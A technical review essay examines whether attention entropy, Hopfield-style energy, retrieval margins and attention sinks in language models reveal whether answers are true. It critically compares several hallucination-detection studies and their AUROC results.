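*Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention* records both the energy and the margin for true and false answers. A large margin rules out the second, third and fourth rows. Other work uses "energy" for unrelated quantities. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) computes its energy from the softmax over the vocabulary at the end of the model, so the identity above does not relate that energy to attention.

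### How large a margin must be

A margin of 5 sounds decisive, but its effect depends on the number of competitors. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, give a condition that guarantees one memory a share of at least 1 − ε of the weight. With β already included in the scores, it reads

margin ≥ log((1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε)

This covers the worst case, in which all the other tokens tie for second place. To be guaranteed 90% of the weight, the top token needs a margin of 4.39 with ten tokens and 9.10 with a thousand. With a thousand tokens, a margin of 5 guarantees only about 13%. Comparing raw margins across prompts of different lengths can therefore be misleading, as can comparing raw entropies, because the maximum entropy also grows with N.

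Choraria and colleagues built their theory around a memory in which each stored item's score is the sum of two parts, one for its match to the query and one for how strongly the context favours it. Suppose each part gives the right item a margin of 2.5 over nine tied competitors. Either part alone would give it 58% of the weight. Together they give it a margin of 5 and 94% of the weight.

In that example, two cues together produced the match and neither would have dominated alone, even though the head's attention looks like the retrieval of a single item. Something similar can happen in an ordinary transformer, because the query comes from the last token's hidden state, which earlier layers may have filled with information from several words. A dot product with a sum of vectors is a sum of dot products, so each of those words can contribute to one token's score. Low entropy and a large margin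 therefore show that the head attends mostly to one position, but not whether one cue or several produced the match.

### Energy and entropy in coherence illusions

*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used energy and attention entropy to study how language models respond to a misleading word. In one of its short Dutch stories, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple. The next morning, she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent because "again" requires that she ate an apple earlier. Human readers often overlook this because the word "apple" has just occurred, an effect psycholinguists call a coherence illusion.

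Each of the 36 stories had four versions, which varied whether the final noun matched the thing Megan ate (the target) and whether it matched the thing she did not eat (the distractor). Takmaz and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, in six Dutch and four multilingual models. In GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, the average surprisal of "an apple" was 17.39 bits when neither matched, 8.54 when only the distractor did, 4.68 when only the target did, and 3.55 when both did. In all ten models, when the target did not match and the ending was therefore incoherent, surprisal was lower if the distractor matched.

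The distractor therefore lowered surprisal by 8.85 bits without a matching target and by only 1.13 bits with one. When the four averages are converted to log-probabilities, the interaction is about −7.7 bits, so the two mentions partly substitute for each other. This is only rough evidence, because the stories swap cues instead of removing them and the figures are averages. The results also concern coherence, not factual truth.

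Takmaz and colleagues measured each head's attention entropy at the token just before the noun, after leaving out the weight the head gave to that token itself and rescaling the rest. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, most of the heads whose entropy depended on whether the distractor matched were in the later half of the layers. Some of these heads attended more broadly when it matched and others more narrowly, so a misleading cue was not consistently linked to more diffuse attention. They also note that broad attention may reflect the gathering of necessary information rather than confusion.

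They then switched off the 25 heads with the largest differences. Surprisal stayed the same when neither noun matched but changed in the other three versions, which suggests that these heads carry information about earlier mentions, whether or not those mentions are relevant. Switching off 25 random heads for comparison would have shown how specific the effect is to these heads.

Their interpretation of energy is harder to accept. They expect a query with one very good match to have low energy, and a query that attends diffusely to several tokens to have high energy. The first expectation agrees with the identity, but the second does not follow from it. Entropy enters the energy with a minus sign, so spreading the attention lowers the energy if the mean attended score stays the same.

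Attention can still be diffuse when energy is high, if the matches are weak. Ten scores of 0 give the maximum entropy and an energy of −2.30, well above −5.06. The high energy and the diffuse attention both result from the lack of a match.

The results did not follow the expected order. When the query was taken just before the noun, energy was highest in the fully coherent stories in which both nouns matched, especially in later layers. When the query was taken at the noun, energy was generally lowest in stories in which neither matched. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that a repeated noun lets the query match several keys, which raises the energy. But extra matches lower the score-based part of the energy, as the first and third rows of the table show.

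The other terms in their formula may explain this. They used the full Hopfield energy, which includes terms for the length of the query and of the longest key, and reported only the total. If those two terms grew by more than the first term fell, energy would rise even with better matches. Separate values for each term would settle this. Without them, the differences show that the measure responds to the wording of the stories, but not why.

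### Where the analogy stops

The length terms are a problem for any trained transformer. In a Hopfield network, the query and the patterns live in the same space, so the distance between them is meaningful. An attention head uses separate learned matrices for queries and keys. Doubling every query and halving every key would leave all scores and outputs unchanged, but it would quadruple one length term and divide the other by four. Full energy could thus rank the same prompts differently for two models with identical behaviour. The score-based energy avoids this problem, although it is still affected by the uniform shifts described above.

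A third learned matrix produces the values that a head copies. A Hopfield update, by contrast, returns an average of the same patterns it matched against. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) notes that this update matches single-head attention if the projection matrices are identity matrices, which leave their input unchanged. Alswaidan and Varner leave learned projections for future work. Ramsauer and colleagues include them, but their value matrix acts on the result after the update. The guarantee that the energy does not rise applies to the update, not to the vector that the head passes on.

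Each attention head in a transformer applies the update once, rather than repeating it until it settles. The next layer has different matrices and computes new keys, so its energy function is different. Calling a head's attention a metastable state describes its attention weights at one moment, and doesn't mean that the model has settled there. Liang and colleagues' picture of stored facts as basins is about how hidden states develop over many layers, so the fixed points of one head aren't evidence for or against it.

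Every layer also has many heads, each with its own energy, and no theorem combines these into one energy for the whole model. Averaging over heads can hide large differences between them. If half the heads in a layer resemble the first row of the table and half the fourth, their average energy is −5.06 and their average entropy is 1.32, or about 3.8 effective tokens, though no head in the layer attends to close to four tokens. Even an exact value for one head's energy does not measure how much that head's output raises the score of "Italy".

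## Attention compared on correct and incorrect answers

Several research teams have compared models' attention across many correct and incorrect answers, using open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some found narrower attention on correct answers, while one found the most extreme concentration on incorrect ones. The teams obtained their answers in two ways, which affects what a difference in attention can mean.

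### Supplied and self-written answers

An experimenter can supply the answers, for example by giving the model "The Colosseum is in the country of Italy", then the same sentence ending in "Spain", and measuring attention both times. The two runs differ only in the answer. Alternatively, the model can write its own answers to many questions, and a person or a program marks each one right or wrong. The right and wrong answers then belong to different questions. For example, the model may be right about the Colosseum and wrong about an obscure Roman villa.

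The models in these studies process text from left to right, so attention at one token can't depend on later tokens. If the experimenter supplies a true and a false answer to the same question, attention during the question is identical in both runs and can't distinguish them. When the model writes its own answers, attention during the question can help predict which ones will be correct. For example, van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, trained a probe on attention in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while the model read trivia questions, before it began its answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention during the answer.

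Van Dijk thinks this supports the idea that ambiguous questions or missing context cause some of the errors. Familiarity with the subject, the shared cause mentioned earlier, could also explain it.

Supplied answers to the same question avoid this problem, but they rule out some methods. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested two methods that ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers vary. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.541. The samples depend only on the question, so they contain no information about which of two supplied answers is true. Aiersilan therefore attributes the failure to the test's design and expects the methods to do better on answers the models write themselves.

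### Energy and margin on 300 pairs

*Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention* is the study closest to the memory theory. It ran 300 pairs of supplied answers through Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. Each pair contained TruthfulQA's best true answer to a question and the first false answer listed for that question. On average, the true answers had lower energy and larger retrieval margins.

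The paper gives the size of these differences as Cohen's dz, the mean difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It was −0.27 for energy and +0.24 for margin. If the differences follow a normal distribution, then

share of pairs in the predicted direction = Φ(|dz|)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 61% for energy and 59% for margin. In other words, the true answer had the lower energy in about 182 of the 300 pairs, and the false answer had it in about 118. The effect is small but unlikely to be chance, since a paired t-test would give a t value of 0.27 × √300, or about 4.7. The paper used a different test, the Wilcoxon test, and reports p-values below 0.001.

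The 61% applies only to two answers to the same question, whereas the answers compared in an AUROC usually belong to different questions. Let r be the correlation between the energies of the two answers to one question. If both groups are normal with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(|dz| × √(1 − r))

If the energies of the correct and incorrect answers to a question were uncorrelated (r = 0), energy alone would have an AUROC of 0.61. The AUROC would fall to 0.58 at r = 0.5 and to 0.55 at r = 0.8. The correlation is probably positive because both answers follow the same question, so the energy of a single answer would be a very weak indicator of whether it is true.

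A logistic regression probe on 15 features derived from energy did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.66. Both answers to each question were in the same split, so no question appeared in both the training and test data. The probe could still have learned differences in style. Namjoo and colleagues got a higher AUROC from style alone on a similar set of TruthfulQA pairs.

Lower energy and a larger margin are together consistent with a head that has one strong match, which fits the single-association account at the level of tokens within a head. However, both figures are averages, and the heads with lower energy may not be the ones with larger margins. Entropy would help to check this, but the paper's abstract reports no entropy result. Several cues in the query can also produce one strong match, as in the earlier example of context-dependent memory.

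The difference appeared mainly in layers 0 to 8. The paper says this is consistent with early layers being critical for matching patterns, but early attention also depends heavily on wording. In the first layer, no head has yet moved information between tokens, so each attention score depends only on two tokens and their positions. If true and false answers use different words, their energy can differ in that layer even if the model has not yet combined the question with the answer. Later layers in this range can do more than compare pairs of tokens, so separate results for each layer matter.

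### Settled associations and narrow attention

In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect narrower attention on correct answers. They hypothesise that a correct answer depends on associations that training has reinforced. The attention patterns that carry those associations should also be stable, meaning that further training would barely change them.

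To measure how settled a pattern is, they calculate how much a head's weights would change if its scores changed. If the score of token i rises slightly, its own weight changes at a rate of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ). The weights sum to 1, so adding these rates over all tokens gives

Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ²

Ostmeier and colleagues base their score, HeadEntropy, on the measure of spread from the table of ten tokens. The measure is low for a head that copies mostly from one token. The argument is that broad attention is unsettled, so a high average across heads should predict an error.

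The formula holds for any softmax, but its link to correctness is a hypothesis. A head that puts all its weight on an irrelevant token also gets a value of zero. The gradient that reaches a head also affects how far training would move it, and Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure that gradient.

They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical parent who asks about giving a 500 mg aspirin tablet for a fever at a body weight of 24 kg. The model recommends half a tablet, which is the right dose for the weight. But 24 kg indicates a child, and doctors avoid giving aspirin to children with a fever because of its link to Reye's syndrome. They suggest that the model attends sharply to the weight when it calculates the dose, because dosing by weight is common in training data, while the attention that would link the weight to the warning about children remains diffuse. One strong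 association could therefore produce a false answer while another part of the model fails to use the cue that would correct it. Some heads would then attend narrowly because of the association that misleads the model.

They also tested the hypothesis on five checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-1B. At each checkpoint, they gave the model the reference answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Between each checkpoint and the next, they compared three groups of examples: the 10% whose answers gained the most log-probability ("learned"), the 10% at the other end ("unlearned"), and the remaining 80% as a control.

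The spread of attention fell further in the learned group than in the control at every step. The pooled difference was −0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is statistically clear (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²) but very small. The unlearned group closely followed the control, so attention did not widen noticeably on the answers that fared worst. Because the test included only true answers, it does not show whether attention narrows in the same way when a model learns a popular misconception.

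### HeadEntropy on self-written answers

In the main evaluation of HeadEntropy, five models wrote their own answers to questions from five datasets, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, medicine, fact-checking and mathematics. The models were Qwen3 with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B. Ostmeier and colleagues averaged the spread of attention over all heads and decided in advance whether a higher average would indicate a correct or an incorrect answer, so the score needed no labelled examples.

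HeadEntropy's mean AUROC was 0.736. If its scores for correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.89 standard deviations between their means. The next-best training-free score, which also uses attention, reached 0.685. HeadEntropy did best in mathematics (0.879) and medicine (0.806), and worst in fact-checking (0.632).

The average conceals a large difference between models.

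| Model | HeadEntropy | A better score on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | none |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | none |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.773, from ICR, a measure of how hidden states change across layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723, from the entropy of the next-token probabilities |

On Llama-3.1-8B, HeadEntropy and the other scores based on attention or hidden states were barely better than guessing. The model's uncertainty about its next word was much more informative. Llama answers directly, while the other four models write out their reasoning first. Ostmeier and colleagues mention this difference but leave the weak result as an open question.

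Llama's attention nevertheless contains information about correctness. A probe that took the attention spread of each head as a separate input reached 0.879 on TriviaQA. Such a probe can weight some heads positively and others negatively, and ignore the rest. So either correct answers come with narrower attention in some heads and broader attention in others, or only a few heads are informative and averaging over all 1,024 hides their signal. In the first case, narrower attention would not be a general sign of truth in this model.

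A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another did no better than the plain average, differing by only 0.001. The pattern across heads therefore seems to depend at least partly on the kind of question.

These results fit the idea that models attend more narrowly when they answer familiar questions, but they do not show how many cues each answer requires. The score is an average across attention heads, from 448 in the smallest model to 4,096 in the largest. Attention could be narrow on a correct answer because one association dominates, or because many heads each copy a different cue. The hypothesis is worded in terms of "associations", in the plural, so it is compatible with both explanations.

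### Supplied answers with and without an evidence passage

Aiersilan measured attention entropy in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with weights compressed to 4 bits each so that the models would fit on a small graphics card. Each dataset had 400 supplied answers, about half of them true. Aiersilan took the entropy at the last token of each answer, averaged it over the heads of one layer, and reported the best result from the first, middle and last layers.

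| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA, with an evidence passage | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |
| FEVER, a set of claims to verify | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| Simple facts | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |

An AUROC above 0.5 means false answers tended to have higher entropy, as in HeadEntropy. With 200 answers in each group, the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.03, and choosing the best of three layers raises the AUROCs slightly. Qwen's AUROC on TruthfulQA is below 0.5 even at its best layer, so none of its three layers showed the expected direction.

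The high values on HaluEval-QA come from the dataset's passages of relevant knowledge, which Aiersilan placed before the questions. On this explanation, attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. The entropy would then show whether an answer agrees with the supplied text, rather than whether the model is recalling a stored fact.

Even this explanation may be too strong, because the best results came from the first layer, where the last answer token's attention depends only on the tokens and their positions. That attention may concentrate because the answer repeats a word from the passage, but it can't reflect an understanding of what the passage says about the question. The last tokens of true and false answers may also differ for reasons unrelated to truth, since language models wrote the false answers in HaluEval-QA and Aiersilan did not control for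 length.

The simple facts are a fairer test of recall. They cover capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, and the true and false versions differ in only one substantive word, such as "Paris" or "Berlin" after a prompt about the capital of France, which largely removes differences in style. The AUROC was still 0.64 to 0.77, so the spread of attention carries some information about whether a short answer is true. However, Aiersilan built the 400 items from only 78 facts, so the items are not all independent. The most informative layer also varied, from the middle one in Mistral to the last one in the other two models.

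A word that fits the prompt may also narrow attention simply because the model assigned it a high probability. "Paris" is both the true answer and by far the most familiar one, so these items can't separate the effect of truth from that of high probability. TruthfulQA separates them better because its false answers are often the familiar ones, and attention entropy distinguished true from false answers only weakly or not at all on that benchmark.

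### Sharper attention on errors

The measure that van Dijk used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a head's attention and a uniform distribution over all T available tokens:

divergence = log T − attention entropy

A high value therefore means narrow attention. Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B wrote their own answers. For each model and dataset, van Dijk averaged each head's divergence over the answer tokens and trained a logistic regression probe on the averages for all heads. The probe's AUROC was about 0.84 on TriviaQA and about 0.79 on HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several passages. On school mathematics, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.95.

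Among the factual datasets, the probes did best on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of about 0.90. But in that task, unusually, the models saw the answer options and had to write only the letter of one. Attention during that letter can show how a model compares the options rather than how it recalls an answer. Each run also had only 272 questions, while the models have hundreds of heads, so the probe had more features than examples.

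Van Dijk found that incorrect answers tended to have higher divergence, meaning sharper attention, particularly among the most extreme values. HeadEntropy instead relies on incorrect answers having broader attention. A trained probe does not need correct answers to have narrower attention overall.

Both observations could be true of the same model. Attention might be broader than usual for most of a wrong answer and extremely narrow at a few points, which would affect an average differently from a measure of the extremes. Longer texts also allow a higher divergence, since its maximum is log T. In van Dijk's test, the probe predicted less well from each head's highest value (AUROC 0.795) than from its average (0.858).

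Named entities were only slightly overrepresented among the words with the most extreme divergence. They made up about 73% of those words, compared with about two thirds of all words in the analysis, since answers to trivia questions consist mostly of names. The 73% figure is therefore also weaker evidence than it seems for van Dijk's interpretation that the signal is concentrated on factual words.

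Finding that attention is narrower or broader on correct answers would not be enough to support either the single-association account or the integration account, because neither predicts a consistent difference. If a true answer comes from one dominant association, some heads may attend to a single token when the model is right. But a dominant false association could produce equally narrow attention when the model is wrong, and van Dijk suggests that errors arise when attention concentrates on misleading tokens. If true answers require several cues, attention might be broader when the model is right, or it could remain narrow, with a different head attending to each cue.

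### Signals spread over many heads

van Dijk also removed the heads that mattered most to the probe. Without the top 5, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.857, almost the same as the original 0.858. Without the top 50, it was 0.872. Removing all the middle layers had the largest effect among the removals of heads or layers, but the AUROC still fell only to 0.844.

Van Dijk removed the top 50 heads' measurements from the probe's input after the language model had written its answers, but did not ablate the heads in the model itself. The result shows that many heads carry overlapping information about correctness, not that the model could have answered equally well without the top 50. One dominant association could affect the attention of many later heads, and a probe could then read the same information from any of them.

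Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, found a similarly wide spread with a different measure. They treated the tokens as points in a network and the attention weights as links between them. From this they calculated eigenvalues, which in this case reduce to one number for each token:

value = average attention the token receives from itself and later tokens − its attention to itself

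For example, a token that gives itself a weight of 0.1 and receives 0.5 from each of ten later tokens has a value of 0.36. High values identify tokens that later tokens attend to heavily. Entropy doesn't measure this, because it describes how one token distributes its attention, not how much attention a token receives over the whole text.

The team sorted these values for each head, kept the largest and trained a probe on them. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 wrote their own answers to questions from six datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were correct. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.889, close to the 0.879 that Ostmeier and colleagues obtained from trained HeadEntropy features on the same model and dataset. Binkowski and colleagues obtained AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.59 from simpler attention scores with no training,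 which again suggests that the useful information lies in differences between heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention values differed between correct and incorrect answers at p < 0.05 in 91% of heads. In all three models, a probe that used all layers did better than a probe on the best single layer. This may not be evidence of integration, because the probe combines the measurements and the language model may not combine the same information when it chooses its answer. A difference in nearly every head may also reflect something general, such as how familiar the question was, rather than many separate cues behind each answer. Sorting the values also removes the link between each value and its token, so the probe can detect that some token received a lot of attention but not whether it was "Colosseum" or a comma.

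### Where the attention goes

Measures that record which tokens receive attention are more relevant to whether a model combines several cues. In an early example, *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) measured attention to the constraints in a question, meaning the conditions that the answer has to meet. A question that asks for a film by a certain director from a certain decade has two constraints. Measuring attention to each one separately can show whether the model attends to both, one or neither, whereas the entropy of a head's attention could be the same in all three cases.

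Lookback Lens, which Ostmeier and colleagues included in their comparison, makes a coarser distinction, between a model's attention to the context it received and its attention to the text it has already written. It assumes that more attention to the context suggests a correct answer. Without training, it reached an AUROC of 0.719 on TriviaQA and 0.645 on fact-checking, slightly better than HeadEntropy on both. But in mathematics its AUROC was 0.376, so correct answers there came with relatively more attention to the model's own text. This makes sense if a model has to use the intermediate steps it has written. Which attention is useful therefore depends on the task, and this limits what any overall measure can show about truthfulness.

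### Interacting factors in four small models

The interpretation of the results in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the integration account. The team put 790 TruthfulQA questions to four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models wrote their own answers, and two researchers labelled them and agreed on 88%. The team recorded the entropy of the next-token probabilities, attention entropy, differences between attention heads, and the size and movement of hidden states.

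Attention entropy was highest in Gemma-3-1B, at 2.40, and between 1.81 and 1.97 in the other three models. Gemma also had the highest hallucination proportions in the incorrect categories. During an answer, attention became broader in all four models. The entropy of the next-token probabilities fell in two of them, meaning they became more certain about the next word, and rose in the other two.

Adeseye and colleagues conclude that no single measure explains truthfulness and that it emerges from interacting components, but this does not follow from their correlations. The heat map they cite relates entropy, confidence, attention, hidden-state movement and memory use to one another, and does not include truthfulness. Such correlations can show that the measures change together, but not that they jointly determine whether an answer is true.

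Comparing the models can't fill this gap. With four models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.95 in absolute value to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The models also differ in training, architecture and average answer length, which ranges from 26 tokens for the DeepSeek model to 431 for Qwen. Any of these differences could explain why one model hallucinates more than another.

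A better test would use the labels that the two researchers assigned. For each model, it could compare attention entropy between true and false answers, then check whether the effect of one measure depends on the value of another. Such a dependence would still not establish the integration account, which concerns contributions to the score of a particular answer. Entropy and hidden-state movement summarize what a network does, and a single strong association could change these summaries at once.

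### Results by study

A score with a fixed direction uses the same direction for every answer, while a trained probe can fit a different direction for each head, so their AUROC values in this table are not directly comparable. The values for trained probes measure how much information attention contains about correctness, but give little evidence of whether correct answers have narrower attention.

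| Study | Answers | Models | Measure | Direction for correct answers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention* | Supplied | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Energy and margin | Lower energy, larger margin | dz = −0.27 and +0.24; trained probe 0.66 |
| Aiersilan | Supplied | Three models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Attention entropy, best of three layers | Lower entropy, clearest with an evidence passage | AUROC 0.87 to 0.94 with the passage; 0.49 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA |
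| Ostmeier and colleagues, checkpoint test | Supplied, true answers only | OLMo-2-1B | Change in 1 − Σw² | Narrower as the model learns the answer | −0.0035 |
| Ostmeier and colleagues, main test | Self-written | Five models, 1.7 to 32 billion parameters | Mean of 1 − Σw², no training | Narrower | AUROC 0.736 on average; 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B |
| van Dijk | Self-written; a letter on TruthfulQA | Three models, 3 to 7 billion parameters | Divergence from uniform, trained probe | Fewer extremes of narrow attention | AUROC 0.77 to 0.95 |
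| Binkowski and colleagues | Self-written | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5 | Attention collected by tokens, trained probe | No single direction | AUROC 0.69 to 0.89 |
| Adeseye and colleagues | Self-written | Four models, 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | Attention entropy and other averages for each model | No comparison of correct with incorrect answers | None |

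## What the spread of attention weights cannot show

An attention weight determines how much a head takes from a token. The effect on the score of "Italy" also depends on the vector the head copies and on what the other heads add, so neither account predicts narrower or broader attention on true answers.

Suppose two attention heads act on the last token of "The Colosseum is in the country of", and the logits of "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain" all start at zero. One head puts all its attention weight on "Colosseum" and adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome". The other puts all its weight on "country" and adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain".

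| | Attention entropy | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" head | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| "country" head | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Sum | | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both heads attend as sharply as possible, yet neither puts "Italy" first by itself. The true answer comes first only when their contributions are added, as the integration account describes. If the "Colosseum" head added 4 to "Italy" instead of 2, it alone would put "Italy" ahead of both rivals, which fits the single-association account. The attention weights are the same either way, so no measure of these weights can distinguish the two cases.

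The result also depends on whether a researcher averages the entropies or the attention patterns. The average of the two heads' entropies is 0. Averaging the attention patterns first gives "Colosseum" and "country" a weight of 0.5 each, and the entropy of this average pattern is 0.69. The difference between the two results, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the heads differ in where they attend. It would be a better sign of several cues than the entropy of single heads, but it is still 0.69 when the "Colosseum" head is strong enough to decide the answer alone.

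Broad attention is just as ambiguous. A head that attends equally to ten tokens may add nothing to the lead of "Italy", because the vectors it copies cancel out or affect all the candidates equally. It may also be reading a single association from several tokens, as in the earlier case of a split name. If the name has four tokens, a head that attends equally to them has an entropy of 1.39, the same as a head that combines four different cues with equal weight. A head may often not need to attend to the whole name, though. Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the early feed-forward layers gather facts about a subject at the last token of its name, where a head can read them from one position.

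### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still assign its weight to some tokens. In most language models, much of that weight goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call a token that collects weight in this way an attention sink.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads with an attention sink, meaning that the first token received an average weight above 0.3. They found one in 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Even when the input was a random sequence of tokens, 91% of LLaMA3-8B's heads still had a sink. The vectors that heads copy from the first token are much shorter than those from other tokens, so they change the hidden state very little.

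Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that a head in Gemma 7B works like an if–else rule. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to a special token that marks the beginning of the text. Its attention has low entropy in both cases, but the head makes a large change in the first and almost none in the second, because the apostrophe's vector is the longest and the beginning marker's is the shortest.

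Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help by slowing the mixing of information between tokens, which could otherwise make the hidden states in a deep model too similar. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if the prompt lacked the beginning marker. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, they found sinks in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. Low average entropy in a large model may therefore come mainly from heads that do very little.

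To see how a sink distorts the measures, let a be the weight on the first token. The entropy splits into two parts:

H = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) + (1 − a) × (entropy over the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1)

The part that concerns the other tokens counts only in proportion to 1 − a. Three made-up cases show the effect.

| First token | "Colosseum" | "country" | Entropy | 1 − Σw² | Entropy without the first token |
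|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.185 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.320 | 0 |

Splitting the available tenth of the attention between two cues raises the entropy by 0.07. Doubling the weight on "Colosseum" raises it by about 0.18, although the head still uses one cue. For 1 − Σw², the measure behind HeadEntropy, the increases are 0.005 and 0.14, so this measure is far more sensitive to how active such a head is than to how many cues it uses.

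HeadEntropy's formula sums over every token, including the first. When Ostmeier and colleagues followed a model through training, HeadEntropy fell by 0.0035 more on newly learned answers than on the control group. In a head like the one in the top row, raising the first token's weight from 0.900 to about 0.902 would lower HeadEntropy by the same amount. Sinks may not have caused the difference, but ruling them out would require a separate result for the first token.

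Attention sinks can also make a large retrieval margin a sign of a poor match. If the first token has the highest score, the margin is the gap between its score and that of the best-matching word, so the margin grows when no word matches well. *Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention* reports larger margins for true answers, but these could reflect poor matches unless the measure excludes the first token.

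Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights, as in the last column, solves part of the problem. But if a head gives the first token 0.999 of its weight, rescaling makes how the remaining 0.001 is spread look as important as the attention of a fully active head. Each head's result therefore needs to be read alongside the total weight it gives to other tokens.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether sinks are empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two views: a sink may be a null position for heads with nothing to attend to, or a place where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes the output. In a model that reads from left to right, the first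 token attends only to itself, so it cannot hold information about the words that follow, but a later sink, such as a comma, can hold information about the words before it.

Whether a model has a sink depends on its training and on how the researcher runs it. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the beginning marker always in first place. Removing the marker from these models reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and made their predictions much worse. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different entropies if only one of them added the marker.

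Newer designs complicate comparisons further. Some models have a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink. Such a head can contribute nothing whatever its entropy. Other models have a learnable sink, an extra parameter that absorbs attention weight without belonging to any token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained the main sink in several heads even with a learnable sink, so the final design leaves it out.

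### Value vectors of different size

Sinks are an extreme case of a more general problem. A head's output is

output = Σⱼ wⱼ f(xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head copies from it. The weights are only half of this product. As *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* points out, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 has twice the effect of a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

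Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of each weighted vector, wⱼf(xⱼ), as BERT processed 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads gave a lot of weight to the token that separates two passages but took very little from it as measured by the weighted vectors, because the vectors f(xⱼ) tended to be shorter where the weights were higher (a rank correlation of −0.69). Ordinary tokens showed almost no such relation (−0.06).

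BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. If the same holds in a model that answers the Colosseum question, a head could give "the" as much weight as "Colosseum" but take much less from it. Entropy would then count both tokens equally, even though the head's output depends mostly on "Colosseum".

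Correcting attention weights for vector length can change conclusions about specific inputs. *C²DLM* (2025), which studies a language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, gives an example with several causal factors. "Exercise" had a lower attention weight than "hormones" but ranked above it after the correction.

The length of a token's weighted vector shows how much the token could change the hidden state, but the vector's direction determines which candidate answer it favors. Even a long vector may have little influence on the answer, because it may raise "Italy" and "Spain" equally or another long vector may cancel it.

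### Information mixed in by earlier layers

Attention weights refer to positions in the text, and after the first layer, the hidden state at a position can contain information from all the words before it. In the example, "country" comes after "Colosseum", so earlier heads may have copied information about the Colosseum to the position of "country". A later head could then use both cues to raise "Italy" more than "Spain" while attending only to "country".

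Chughtai and colleagues found that, in some heads, the part of the output that came from the relation's tokens often favoured the correct answer over other answers of the same type. The relation alone could not explain this preference. They attribute it to information about the subject moving to those tokens, though they did not study the process rigorously.

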